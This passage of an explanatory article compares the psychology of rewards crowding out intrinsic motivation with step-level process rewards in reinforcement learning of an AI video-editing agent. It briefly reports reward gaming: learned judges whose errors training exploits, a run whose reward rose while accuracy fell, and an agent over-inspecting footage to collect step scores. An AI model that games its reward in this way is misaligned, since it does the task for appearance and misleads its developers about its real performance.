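# Can added rewards for intermediate steps crowd out the behaviour they were meant to support?

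## What would it mean for an added reward to crowd out behaviour?

Psychologists and economists say that a reward crowds out an activity when adding it leads to less of that activity, or less of some valued part of it, than adding no reward would have. The idea reached economics around 1970 through Richard Titmuss, who argued in a book on blood donation that payment could erode people's willingness to give. Few economists believed it then because hard evidence was lacking, but psychologists were starting to run experiments on much the same question. Developers of AI agents now face a version of this problem. They can train an agent on a score for the finished job alone or add scores for the steps along the way, and the added scores sometimes produce a worse agent.

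Two experiments rewarded intermediate steps, one with pupils and the other with an AI agent. The first, in Dallas, paid second graders $2 for each book they read, up to twenty books a semester, if they scored at least 80 percent on a short computer quiz about it. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) explains that the aim was higher achievement, and reading books was a means to it. In the second, described in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a language model to edit film trailers by looking through footage, calling editing tools and delivering a cut, often over dozens of turns. The model received a score for the finished edit, and in some training runs a separate AI judge also scored every turn, including those spent inspecting footage.

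The Institute of Education Sciences (2010), part of the US Department of Education, calls the Dallas scheme an "input" experiment because it rewarded behaviour that should lead to better grades. "Output" experiments pay for the grades or test scores themselves. The agent's per-turn scores are input rewards in the same sense, although the agent also received output rewards, whereas the pupils earned nothing for their test scores.

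### Why a person reads

Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". Extrinsic motivation is doing it to get some separate outcome. A child might read to find out how the story ends, which is intrinsic, or to earn the two dollars, which is extrinsic, and most children presumably have some of each motivation. On this definition, a motive can come from within the person and still be extrinsic, as when a student does her homework without supervision because she believes it will help her career.

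Nobody can observe motivation directly, so experimenters usually rely on a free-choice measure. They tell participants that the task is over, then leave them alone with it and other things to do. Participants expect no payment or approval for carrying on, so experimenters treat any time they still spend on the task as a sign of intrinsic motivation. The common alternative is to ask participants how interesting they found the task.

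### How a reward changes an agent

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. For a language-model agent the policy is the trained network, which assigns a probability to each thing the agent might write or do next. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities by trial and error. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, a grader scores them, and an update to the network makes the actions in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less so. The size of the push is the advantage, a measure of how much better an attempt scored than a baseline. In the method Zhao and colleagues used, the baseline is the average of the group:

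$$A_i = \frac{o_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $o_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) Four attempts that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 get advantages of about −1.2, 0, 0 and +1.2. Training makes the worst attempt less likely and the best more likely, while the two in the middle have no effect. The agent doesn't need any information about the score, because the score changes the network only after the attempt is over, whereas the Dallas pupils knew how much they would be paid for a book before they opened it.

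An outcome reward scores only the final result. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining the two kinds of score, makes the usual case for outcome rewards, which is that they are reliable and hard to game when the check on the final answer is trustworthy. But every action in an attempt receives the same advantage. On one of the trailer tasks, adding sound and transitions to a rough cut, the untrained model took 87 turns on average. The AI judge rated 17 percent of those turns helpful, 36 percent harmful and the rest neutral, but a single final score pushes all of them in the same direction.

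Developers add step-level rewards, also called process rewards, to get around this. These are scores for intermediate steps, and a process reward model is a model that scores another model's steps. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, calls most turns "unsupervised" under outcome-only training. That is a little strong for the method above, where every turn gets a signal, although neighbouring turns get the same one. But the practical complaint is fair, and the problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

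The remedy is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide what makes a step good. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish models that judge whether a step is correct from models that estimate how much it contributes to the final answer. The two assessments can differ. For example, looking at the footage may be a sensible step but contribute nothing if the agent has already looked at it five times. Process reward models are also learned, and they have errors that training can exploit.

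Zhao and colleagues combined the two signals by adding them. For turn $t$ of attempt $i$,

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

where the last term compares the turn's score with the scores of the same-numbered turn in the other attempts, and the weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. Suppose an edit came out slightly worse than its group, with an outcome advantage of −0.4, but one inspection along the way scored 1.2 standard deviations above its peers. The sum is −0.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = +0.2. Training now makes that inspection more likely, although it belonged to a below-average edit. Sometimes this is exactly what the developer wants, because the inspection was good and a later mistake spoiled the result. Sometimes the inspection was useless and the judge liked it anyway. (The theory of reward shaping, which deals with adding rewards to speed up learning without changing the goal,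 tries to say when such additions are safe.)

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Machine-learning researchers also use the term "intrinsic reward", which causes much confusion. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, start from Ryan and Deci's definition and borrow the homework example, but their survey covers bonuses that the agent's own program computes, for instance for reaching situations that are new or surprising to it. The total reward is usually a weighted sum of this bonus and the task reward, $r = \alpha r_{\text{int}} + \beta r_{\text{ext}}$.

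In the psychology of crowding out, intrinsic motivation is the motivation that was already there, which the added reward might damage, whereas in machine learning the intrinsic reward is itself the addition. An experiment in which a curiosity bonus distracts an agent from its task would therefore show an added reward doing harm, but it would not be evidence that rewards damage an agent's interest in anything. The trailer agent's per-turn scores come from an outside judge, so they are not intrinsic in either sense.

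### The additive prediction

The simplest expectation is that a new reward adds to the motivation a person already has. A pupil who would read five books unpaid might read four more if paid $2 a book. On this view, she reads nine while the money lasts and goes back to five when it stops. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call the economists' version of this the separability assumption. It holds that a person's response to an incentive does not depend on her other motives, and that those motives work just as well with the incentive in place.

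*What Happens When Payments End?*, an article on financial incentives, reports that people tend to go back to what they did before soon after payments stop. The article treats this as a disappointment, which it is for a conservation programme that paid farmers in the hope of forming a habit. But the additive view also predicts this return to earlier behaviour, so it should not count as crowding out.

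Economists say a reward "crowds out" behaviour when it produces less than they would predict by adding the reward's effect to people's existing motivation, even if the behaviour increases. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes discuss an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala in which 192 German students could contribute to a common fund. Purely self-interested players would have given 25 units, but the students gave 37. With a large bonus for the top contributor, self-interested players would have given 50. If the students had still given 12 more than that, contributions would have reached about 62, but they gave 53. The bonus raised contributions by 16 units but crowded out most of the students' extra generosity. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reserve "strong crowding out" for incentives that leave less of the behaviour than there was without them, in which case offering the reward does harm.

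The agent's advantage is also a sum of scores, but summing the scores does not guarantee that the agent learns each behaviour as well as it would alone. An agent has a limited number of turns, so the policy with the highest combined score may do worse on the final edit than a policy trained only for the edit.

### Worse while the reward is in force

Arguments about crowding out often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The most direct is that the rewarded behaviour, or the result it should lead to, gets worse while people are still receiving the reward. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes open with a recollection by the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked in the Executive Office of the President in the early 1950s. Staff willingly came in on Saturdays to finish Friday's meetings, but after a presidential order gave them overtime pay for it, Saturday meetings "virtually disappeared".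 However, overtime pay also made each meeting cost money, and the chairman was the one who proposed them, so the staff may have been as willing to attend as before.

Testing this claim requires comparing a group that gets the reward with a similar group that does not, over the same period and with the same measurements. Fryer's Dallas study met most of these conditions. He randomly assigned 21 of 42 schools to the payments, and the average pupil in those schools earned $13.81 for reading about seven books. But Fryer could not collect the number of books read in the unpaid schools, so we can't tell whether the paid pupils read more or fewer than they would have without the money. The effect on reading ability is easier to judge because both groups took reading tests. The paid schools scored 0.012 standard deviations higher, with a standard error of 0.069, so the data show no clear effect in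 either direction.

For an agent, the reward counts as in force if it was still part of training when the developers stopped to test the policy. The right comparison is then an agent trained on the outcome reward alone, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Training with a constant step-level reward raised the average across the trailer tasks from 0.284 for the untrained model to 0.334, but training on the outcome reward alone raised it to 0.413. With the step-level reward, the agent inspected more, viewing 144 frames per attempt compared with 84 under the outcome reward alone. Its edits were worse, partly because 44 percent of attempts hit a budget limit before they were complete. On the longest task, however, the step-level reward helped.

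The training score cannot replace a separate measure of the result. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Lower after the reward ends

Crowding out can mean that a behaviour increases while a reward lasts, then drops below its original level once the reward stops. *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior* (Gneezy, Meier and Rey-Biel, 2011) gives the example of a child who reads now because of an incentive but then enjoys reading less and seeks it out less over a lifetime. The undermining effect, the best-known finding in this literature, is closely related, but it is measured by comparing people who were rewarded with people who never were.

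To show that a reward pushed behaviour below its original level, researchers need to measure the behaviour before the reward and more than once afterwards. They also need a group that never received the reward, because interest in a puzzle or a picture book may fade anyway. *The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement*, an experimental paper on temporary rewards, found a reliable dip immediately after the incentive ended, followed by a return to the initial level or above it. Researchers who measured only during the dip would have reported lasting harm. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes similarly distinguish a response to the situation, which goes away with the incentive, from a change in what people want, which stays. They give the example of foreigners who eat a lot of pasta in Italy, whose meals back home would show whether their tastes had changed.

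Withdrawing a reward is harder to define for agents. All rewards stop when training ends, and the policy stays where the last update left it, so nothing returns it to its old level. A closer equivalent is to remove the step-level reward and keep training on the outcome. Zhao and colleagues did this in one run, reducing the step-level reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. The final agent viewed 130 frames per attempt, still well above the 84 of the agent that never had step-level rewards, and its average score was the highest of all, at 0.447. There is no sign of a drop below the original level, but twenty more updates on the outcome reward are very different from leaving a child alone with a book and no reward for reading it.

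### Losses in what goes unrewarded

A reward may also work as intended on the behaviour it targets while other parts of the task suffer. A pupil who is paid $2 for each book they read may spend the afternoon reading and have less time for arithmetic. This is effort substitution, a shift of limited time or effort from unrewarded to rewarded work, and it can happen without any loss of interest in arithmetic. It is consistent with the additive view of motives, so a fall in unrewarded work is poor evidence that payment has damaged anyone's motivation, though it can still be a good reason not to pay.

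The comparison is again between a rewarded group and an unrewarded one, but on work that earned no reward. The Dallas tests included mathematics, where the paid schools were ahead by 0.079 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.086, so there is no sign that reading gained at the expense of mathematics. Fryer also asked pupils in all three cities of the study about habits such as finishing homework and asking teachers for help. The overall index barely moved, but Fryer points out that pupils may have substituted between tasks, which an index that adds the answers together can hide. Likewise, a loss in any part of an agent's behaviour that neither the step scores nor the final score covers will show up only if someone measures it separately, in the agent with step-level rewards and in the agent without them.

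## What did the early experiments by Deci and Lepper show?

Most of the early evidence concerns what people do after a reward has ended. Around 1970 Edward Deci, a doctoral student in social psychology, asked whether paying people for something they already enjoyed would make them less interested in it once the money stopped. He published three experiments on the question in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), with samples of 24, 24 and 8 undergraduates. Deci expected people's interest to fall below its original level, whereas behaviourists, who dominated psychology at the time, made the additive prediction that it would return to that level.

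### Puzzles, headlines and praise

In the first experiment, students assembled three-dimensional SOMA puzzle pieces to match pictures. Each student came to three sessions on separate days. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room on a pretext for eight minutes. The student could carry on with the puzzles, read a magazine or do nothing, while a hidden observer timed any work on the puzzles. The free-choice measure comes from this procedure. In the second session, Deci paid one group $1 for each puzzle they solved, and in the third he told them that the budget had covered only one paid session. He never mentioned money to the other group.

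Between the first session and the third, the time paid students spent on the puzzle during the break fell relative to that of unpaid students, but the evidence was weak. In *Beyond Reinforcement*, Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico call the effect only marginally significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce a gap that large between 5 and 10 percent of the time. This is unlikely to be a hostile reading, since Richard Ryan is Deci's long-standing collaborator. They also concede that the 1971 paper would very likely not be published today.

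Calder and Staw (1973), in *The Interaction of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, noticed that the paid students' puzzle time in the break rose markedly in the second session before it dropped in the third. The students may have tired of SOMA puzzles by then. A student earning a dollar a puzzle may also well have used the break to practise, so break time in the second session probably did not measure unpaid interest. Deci also asked the students how interesting and enjoyable they found the task, and their answers did not differ between groups or sessions. If the money had changed how they felt about the puzzles, their answers would probably have shown some sign of it, although a modest shift could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

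In the second experiment, two teams of four students wrote headlines for a college newspaper on schedules that did not overlap. The experimenter, whom both teams took for a supervisor, secretly timed each headline. After four ordinary weeks, one team earned $0.50 a headline for three weeks and then learned that the money had run out. The experimenter kept timing both teams for another three weeks, and for two weeks the following semester. Deci treated faster work as a sign of more intrinsic motivation. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the team that had lost its pay hardly improved and tended to be absent more often.

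Calder and Staw dismissed this experiment in a footnote, which seems fair. Half of the unpaid team dropped out, so the apparent improvement may partly reflect who stayed. It is also unclear whether speed measures interest, since a bored writer might want to finish quickly too.

In the third experiment, Deci repeated the puzzle design with praise instead of money. He told students who solved a puzzle that they had done very well and that many others had not finished it. He told those who failed that the puzzle was hard and that they had been making good progress. The unpraised group's puzzle time declined over the sessions, but the praised group's did not. Deci concluded that praise tended to increase intrinsic motivation, though "protect" might be more accurate than "increase".

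In all three experiments, as Ryan and colleagues acknowledge, the groups differed before any reward was introduced. This is a problem because Deci compared changes over time, and a group that happens to start unusually high or low will tend to move back toward the average whatever the experimenter does. With so few people in each group, that movement can look a lot like an effect of money or praise.

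Deci addressed part of this in experiments published in 1972, where he randomly assigned students to conditions and measured free choice once, at the end. Students who expected money for each puzzle again spent less free time on the task than unpaid students, while those who got $2 just for taking part did not differ from unpaid students. But Calder and Staw point out that, in the same series, students spent more time on the puzzles when Deci handed over the per-puzzle money before the free-choice period instead of after it. Deci suggested that these students felt overpaid and were making up for it. That is possible, but his theory would predict the opposite, since already having the money should make the payment harder to ignore.

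### The nursery-school experiment

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran a better test in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Rewards* (1973). They put magic markers out in nursery-school classrooms during free play and unobtrusively recorded how long each child drew with them. They kept only the children who showed the most interest, about half of the total according to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, a review comparing psychological and economic research. They then randomly assigned the final sample of 51 children to three groups.

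Each child then drew pictures in a separate room. The researchers asked children in the expected-award group to draw in order to win a "Good Player" award, a certificate with a gold star and a red ribbon. Children in the unexpected-award group drew without hearing about the award and received it afterwards. A third group neither expected nor received an award.

About two weeks later, the markers returned to the classrooms, with no award on offer. The children who had expected an award for drawing spent 8.59 percent of their free-play time with the markers, compared with 18.09 percent in the unexpected-award group and 16.73 percent in the no-award group. Only the expected-award group had dropped significantly below its own earlier level.

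Children in the unexpected-award group got the same ribbon as the expected-award group, after the same kind of drawing session, and they went on drawing as much as children who got nothing. So the expected-award group's loss of interest must have come from something about drawing *for* the prize, rather than from receiving it or from the attention that went with it.

Lepper and his colleagues favoured the overjustification account, in which the child infers from the deal that she was drawing to get the ribbon. Calder and Staw thought the offer itself might be responsible. A child could take it as a bribe, or reason that adults only give prizes for things that aren't much fun. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because every child who drew for the prize had also heard the offer.

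Lepper's measure was also better than Deci's. Deci's students were still in the middle of a laboratory experiment and may have thought they were supposed to keep performing. Lepper's children were observed days later in their own classroom, where they had everything else they normally played with.

In a later paper, *Overjustification in a Token Economy*, Greene, Sternberg and Lepper (1976) stress that the overjustification hypothesis never predicted harm from all rewards, or even from all expected ones. It covers activities that people already find interesting, under conditions that make them see the activity as a means to a reward, and it concerns what they do later, when they expect no reward. The researchers add that a prize for doing well should do less damage than a prize for merely taking part, because it tells people they are good at something.

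### Several weeks of rewards in the classroom

Schools and clinics use rewards very differently from a single ribbon. In a token economy, people repeatedly earn points or credits for a desired behaviour and exchange them for things they want. Defenders of these programmes argued that repeated rewards would not reduce interest, and Feingold and Mahoney (1975) reported that five children did more of an activity after a period of rewards than before. But the study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell what the children would have done without the rewards.

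Greene and colleagues set up a token economy with a comparison group in two classrooms of fourth and fifth graders. The 44 children could choose among four mathematics games for an hour each day, including tangrams and peg boards with rubber bands. After 13 days of ordinary play, the experimenter announced that three hours with certain "target" games would earn credit for one level in the school's mathematics programme, which counted towards certificates and trophies. Thirteen days later she ended the scheme, saying that other children resented the unfair advantage. The researchers kept recording for another 13 days.

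The study had four groups of 11 children. One group earned credit for the two games they had played most, another for the two they had played least, and a third for two games they chose themselves. The control group earned credit for all four games, so the rewards gave them no reason to prefer one game over another. The staff did not know which group each child was in. The table gives average minutes per day on the target games. Each control row shows the control group's time on comparable games, such as their own two favourites.

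| Target games | Group | Before | During rewards | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most played | Rewarded | 19.3 | 25.6 | 14.7 |
| | Control | 17.8 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| Chosen by the child | Rewarded | 14.5 | 21.9 | 6.8 |
| | Control | 13.8 | 14.8 | 16.1 |
| Least played | Rewarded | 6.7 | 22.4 | 3.5 |
| | Control | 6.1 | 10.6 | 11.7 |

The rewards clearly increased the time children spent on the target games while they lasted, but afterwards all three rewarded groups spent less time on those games than they had at the start. The evidence of a loss is strongest for the children who chose their own games, whose time fell to less than half its original level while the control group's time on comparable games rose slightly.

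The results for the other two groups are harder to interpret. Children rewarded for playing their favourite games fell significantly below their starting level, but so many control children also played their own favourites less that the rewarded and control groups ended up about the same. With the least-played games, the final gap between the groups was 8.2 minutes, but the control group had gained 5.6 minutes and the rewarded group had lost only 3.2. Most of this "overjustification effect" therefore comes from control children spending more time on games they had previously ignored. The rewards may have prevented the same increase in the rewarded group, which would be a real harm, but different from destroying an existing interest. The larger effect for the least-played games also runs against the theory, which predicts a larger effect for activities people like.

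The result was strong for self-chosen games, even though choice is supposed to make people feel less controlled. Greene and colleagues point out that the children who chose their games had to think about the reward scheme and write down which games they wanted credit for. That resembles the nursery children's agreement to draw for a ribbon.

The researchers also checked whether the rewarded children were just tired of their games. If so, the children who had played most should have played least later on, but the correlations between earlier and later playing time were positive or close to zero. This counts against tiredness, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't rule out every child losing interest by a similar proportion. The samples were very small by this point, because three control children had left the school and the researchers had excluded one child who had not responded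 to the rewards.

Greene and colleagues say their results do not show that well-designed token programmes "always, or even typically" reduce later interest. They had deliberately left out features of good programmes, such as phasing the rewards out gradually. Token programmes also tend to serve people who rarely do the behaviour being rewarded. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper about behavioural therapy, mentions a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which the average effect did not differ from zero.

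### Do the findings replicate?

A later direct replication of Deci's first experiment, also with 24 undergraduates, did not find the effect. Time on the puzzles fell in both groups, and students varied greatly. This should lower confidence in the original result somewhat, but 24 people are too few to establish or refute the effect.

Other researchers have mostly changed the task or the reward, which tests how far the idea extends but is less useful for checking the original numbers. Of these studies, the most similar to the nursery experiment is a doctoral dissertation by Colvin (1973), described by Greene and colleagues. Colvin recruited schoolchildren with a known interest in art and gave some of them tokens for time spent with their preferred materials. The others received tokens regardless of which materials they used. After four weeks the tokens stopped, and the children who had been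 rewarded for using their preferred materials then spent a smaller share of their time on them than the comparison group did. Both groups had received tokens and lost them, so disappointment at the loss is unlikely to explain the difference.

Warneken and Tomasello (2008) found a similar pattern in toddlers of about 20 months, who readily help adults pick up dropped objects. Toddlers who got a toy cube for helping went on to help less often than those who got praise or no response.

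Murayama and colleagues (2010) found the same contrast between expected and unexpected rewards in adults. They promised one group money for each success at a stopwatch game and surprised the other group with a comparable payment. The group that had expected the money later chose to play less. Albrecht and colleagues tried to replicate and extend this study and failed. Di Domenico and Ryan (2017), in *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, object that the new task, telling pictures apart, may never have been interesting, and that Albrecht's team did not measure free choice. Both objections are fair, but if researchers can explain every failure by saying the task was too dull, the hypothesis becomes very difficult to test. They therefore need to show that people enjoy a task before they start rewarding it.

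### During the reward, afterwards and elsewhere

These experiments contain little evidence that a reward makes behaviour worse while it is in force, because they were designed to study what happens later. The nursery study is a partial exception, since pictures drawn by children who expected the award were rated lower in quality. They averaged 2.18 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.85 in the unexpected-award group, who did not yet know about the award, and 2.69 in the group with no award. However, the children only had to draw to get the award, and had no particular reason to draw well. Greene and colleagues found no systematic loss of accuracy or speed on the rewarded mathematics games, although that scheme also rewarded time rather than quality.

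Kruglanski, Friedman and Zeevi (1971) found some evidence that a reward can worsen performance. They promised some children a laboratory tour for taking part in an experiment, and those children did worse on tests of recall and creativity than children who were not promised one. Calder and Staw cite this study against Deci's view that payments for mere participation are harmless.

The evidence for a loss after the reward ends is better, mainly because the studies had comparison groups. The nursery children who drew for the prize and the older children who chose their games both ended up spending less time on the rewarded activity than they had before, and less than the comparison groups did. The older children's drop also doesn't look like the brief dip that *The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement* describes, since the group's time on its chosen games stayed below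 its lowest baseline level throughout the 13 days after the rewards ended. Neither study checked whether the loss lasted for months. Some of the children may also have been holding out for another offer, which would reduce their free play without changing how much they liked the activity.

In the mathematics classrooms, rewards drew effort away from unrewarded work, which is an example of effort substitution. The total time children spent on the four games did not differ reliably between groups or phases, and the control group spent roughly 25 minutes a day throughout. Children rewarded for their favourite games spent 25.6 minutes a day on those two alone, so they must have nearly abandoned the others. When the rewards ended, they shifted time back to the other games. The children who lost interest in their chosen games were therefore not doing less mathematics, and a teacher who cared only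 about the total would have seen neither harm nor benefit from the scheme.

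## Why do reviews of the same experiments disagree?

Most of these experiments involved a few dozen people, so researchers have tried to get a firmer answer by combining them. In *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) counted nine earlier meta-analyses of the undermining effect, then added their own on the separate question of performance. The best-known dispute is between two groups that reviewed largely the same experiments. Judy Cameron and David Pierce, of the University of Alberta, concluded that rewards do little harm and that teachers can easily avoid what harm there is. Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner concluded that tangible rewards such as money, prizes and certificates do substantial harm.

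### How a meta-analysis combines experiments

A meta-analysis puts the results of many experiments on a common scale and averages them, usually giving larger experiments more weight. The scale in this literature is the effect size $d$, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{rewarded}} - \bar{x}_{\text{unrewarded}}}{s}$$

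A negative $d$ means that the rewarded group showed less interest afterwards. Because the formula divides by the spread, reviewers can combine an experiment that measured how long students spent on puzzles with one that measured the share of playtime children spent drawing.

Suppose $d$ is −0.40 in an experiment with an eight-minute free-choice period. Converting this to minutes requires knowing how much people in the same group vary. Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, use a standard deviation of 2.6 minutes, which they took from two fairly large experiments by Pretty and Seligman. With that figure, the average rewarded person spends 0.40 × 2.6 = 1.04 minutes, or about 62 seconds, less on the task than the average unrewarded person. The two groups still overlap a great deal. If the times follow a bell curve, there is about a 61 percent chance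 that a randomly chosen rewarded person will spend less time on the task than a randomly chosen unrewarded person, compared with 50 percent if the reward had no effect.

Reviewers also check whether the results vary more than chance would explain. If they do, the average may combine different effects, and the reviewer can split the experiments into more similar subgroups or remove extreme results as outliers. Each reviewer also has to decide which experiments to include, how to group them and what to do when a paper reports too little to calculate $d$. Two careful reviewers can therefore get different averages from the same literature.

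### The exchange from 1994 to 2001

Cameron and Pierce's first meta-analysis, published in 1994, covered about 100 experiments that had appeared by 1991. They found that praise increased both free-choice time and reported interest. Tangible rewards did harm only when people expected them and received them regardless of how well they performed. These rewards reduced free-choice time ($d$ = −0.26), a drop that Cameron and Pierce convert to about 41 seconds out of eight minutes. People who had received them said they liked the task as much as anyone else. Cameron and Pierce told teachers they had no reason to resist incentive systems.

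In 1996 the same journal published three critical replies: one by Lepper, Keavney and Drake, one by Ryan and Deci, and one by Alfie Kohn, whose book *Punished by Rewards* argues against incentives. The critics accused Cameron and Pierce of leaving out important studies, mishandling the statistics and averaging over conditions that should be kept separate. Lepper and his colleagues thought it was meaningless even to ask about the overall effect of rewards.

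Cameron and Pierce replied that other people kept making claims about the overall effect. They quoted an introductory psychology textbook that summed up the research as "A reward a day makes work out of play." They argued that if students and teachers were learning that rewards in general destroy interest, it was reasonable to check that claim. They also said that the missing studies mostly lacked an unrewarded group or were on other topics. Their critics, they said, should reanalyse the data instead of complaining about the analysis.

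Deci's group did so. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, pooled 128 experiments, of which 101 measured free choice and 84 asked people how interesting they found the task. They sorted expected tangible rewards by what people had to do to get them:

- A task-noncontingent reward does not depend on the task. Deci's payment of $2 for just taking part is an example.
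- An engagement-contingent reward requires people to work on the task, but not to finish it or do it well. The nursery-school children's ribbon was one of these.
- A completion-contingent reward requires them to finish something, as when Deci paid $1 for each solved puzzle.
- A performance-contingent reward requires them to do well or reach a set standard, such as beating 80 percent of other participants.

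The table shows their average effects, partly from the fuller account in Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*.

| Reward | Free choice ($d$) | Self-reported interest ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| All tangible rewards | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Unexpected | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Task-noncontingent | −0.14 | +0.21 |
| Engagement-contingent | −0.40 | −0.15 |
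| Completion-contingent | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Performance-contingent | −0.28 | −0.01 |

Chance could easily explain the results for unexpected and task-noncontingent rewards, and for performance-contingent rewards on self-reported interest. The other effects are statistically significant, but the losses in reported interest are small. One experiment also noticeably affects the free-choice figure for completion-contingent rewards, which Deci and colleagues give as −0.44 after removing that experiment as an outlier.

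These results support the critics' objection to an overall average. For free choice, the average across all rewards was −0.24, but the reviewers had 92 studies of tangible rewards and only 21 of praise. If psychologists had run equal numbers of each, the average would have been close to zero, even though the effect of each kind of reward would have been the same.

Deci's group also looked at how long the loss lasts. They divided the studies of children and tangible rewards into those that measured free choice immediately, a few days later, and at least a week later. The average effect was between −0.40 and −0.53 in all three groups, so the loss was more than a brief dip after the reward stopped. But a week is short compared with a school year, and the three averages came from different experiments rather than from following the same children over time.

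Cameron, Banko and Pierce answered in *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (2001), subtitled "The Myth Continues". Their new meta-analysis separated interesting tasks from dull ones. On interesting tasks, they found that expected, tangible rewards did harm when they were only loosely tied to performance. Rewards tied to a level of performance either increased motivation or made no difference. Rewards for dull tasks increased the time people spent on them when free to choose. They still maintained that rewards are not harmful in general.

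The reviews' estimates are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Cameron and Pierce's −0.26 and the −0.40 for engagement-contingent rewards describe roughly the same kind of reward, and they differ by about 21 seconds in an eight-minute period. The two groups of reviewers disagreed more about how often such a loss occurs outside the laboratory and whether it is large enough to worry about. Cameron and Pierce estimated that a pupil given gold stars for reading might later read for 3 minutes 25 seconds less in a 40-minute free period, and took this as a sign that the problem was minor, though a teacher trying to encourage reading for pleasure might disagree.

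### Interesting and dull tasks

Cameron and Pierce's 1994 analysis pooled dull and interesting tasks. Deci's group left out the dull ones because the undermining hypothesis covers only activities that people already enjoy. They excluded tasks that the experimenters had chosen to be boring and tasks that participants had rated below the midpoint of an interest scale before any reward.

The difference between interesting and dull tasks matters when the same experiment includes both. Deci and colleagues found eleven such experiments with a free-choice measure. Tangible rewards had an average effect of −0.68 on the interesting tasks and +0.18 on the dull ones, though the second figure was not clearly different from zero. In 1996, Lepper and colleagues had reported a similar contrast in three experiments. Cameron and Pierce pointed to a fourth, by Mynatt and colleagues, in which rewards had positive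 effects on both kinds of task. This is a good reason not to rely on three experiments, but it weakens the later result based on eleven much less.

However, pooling dull and interesting tasks cannot explain most of the disagreement. When Deci's group put the dull-task results back into their analysis, every loss in free choice they had found remained. Only one of the losses in self-reported interest, the one for completion-contingent rewards, stopped being significant. The choice of tasks greatly affects what a reviewer would predict for a particular activity, but dull tasks were too small a part of this literature to change the averages much.

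### What a person has to do for the reward

The rewards can be hard to sort into the four types. The Dallas payments, for example, rewarded pupils for both finishing a book and passing a quiz on it, so they could reasonably count as completion-contingent or performance-contingent.

Reviews have reached different results for performance-contingent rewards because they counted different experiments under that label. Tang and Hall's 1995 meta-analysis found that these rewards reduced free-choice time, whereas Cameron and Pierce had found no significant effect. Cameron and Pierce checked Tang and Hall's seven studies and argued that six had rewarded people for doing the task, not for doing it well. They said they were following definitions that Deci and Ryan had published in 1985, and counted ten studies of performance-contingent rewards themselves. Deci's group later counted 32 with a free-choice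 measure and found an effect of −0.28.

Cameron and Pierce advised teachers to avoid the negative effect by rewarding pupils for solving problems, completing work or reaching a set level of performance. This advice treats payment for each solved puzzle as safe, but Deci paid his students that way in 1971, and his group classes such payments as completion-contingent, with an average effect of −0.36. The advice is also hard to reconcile with the 1985 definitions, which put payment for completing a task in the same category as payment for working on it, the category that Cameron and Pierce themselves identified as the harmful one.

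The evidence favours Deci's group here. Their completion category included 20 experiments with a free-choice measure, and the average loss was about as large as for engagement-contingent rewards. On average, finishing something did not protect people's interest in these studies, though a theory might predict that it would by making them feel competent.

### What the unrewarded group heard

A performance-contingent reward gives people information as well as money. Someone who receives $3 for beating 80 percent of participants also learns that they did well. An experimenter can compare this person with someone who got neither the money nor the feedback, which tests the combined effect of both, or with someone who got the same feedback without the money, which isolates the effect of the payment. In their 1994 review, Cameron and Pierce combined results from the two designs.

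When everyone in the rewarded group got the full reward, Deci and colleagues found an average effect on free choice of −0.15 if the control group heard nothing about its performance, and −0.20 if it heard the same good news as the rewarded group. The payment therefore seems to have reduced interest a little even after allowing for the praise it implied, although the difference between the two averages is far too small to measure the benefit of that praise.

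In another six studies, some or all of the rewarded people received less than the full reward, and the control group received no feedback. The effect was −0.88, the largest in the review. Deci's group stress this result because some people in real incentive schemes receive less than the full reward, whereas most laboratory experiments reward everyone as if they had excelled. This is a good reason to take the result seriously as evidence about such schemes.

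The −0.88 effect is weaker evidence about money. The people who got a small reward had also learned that they did badly, and the control group had not. In the three studies that also told the control group they had done badly, adding a reward had almost no effect (−0.03). Three studies cannot establish that the money was harmless, but much of the −0.88 may have come from telling people they had done badly.

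### What people do and what they report

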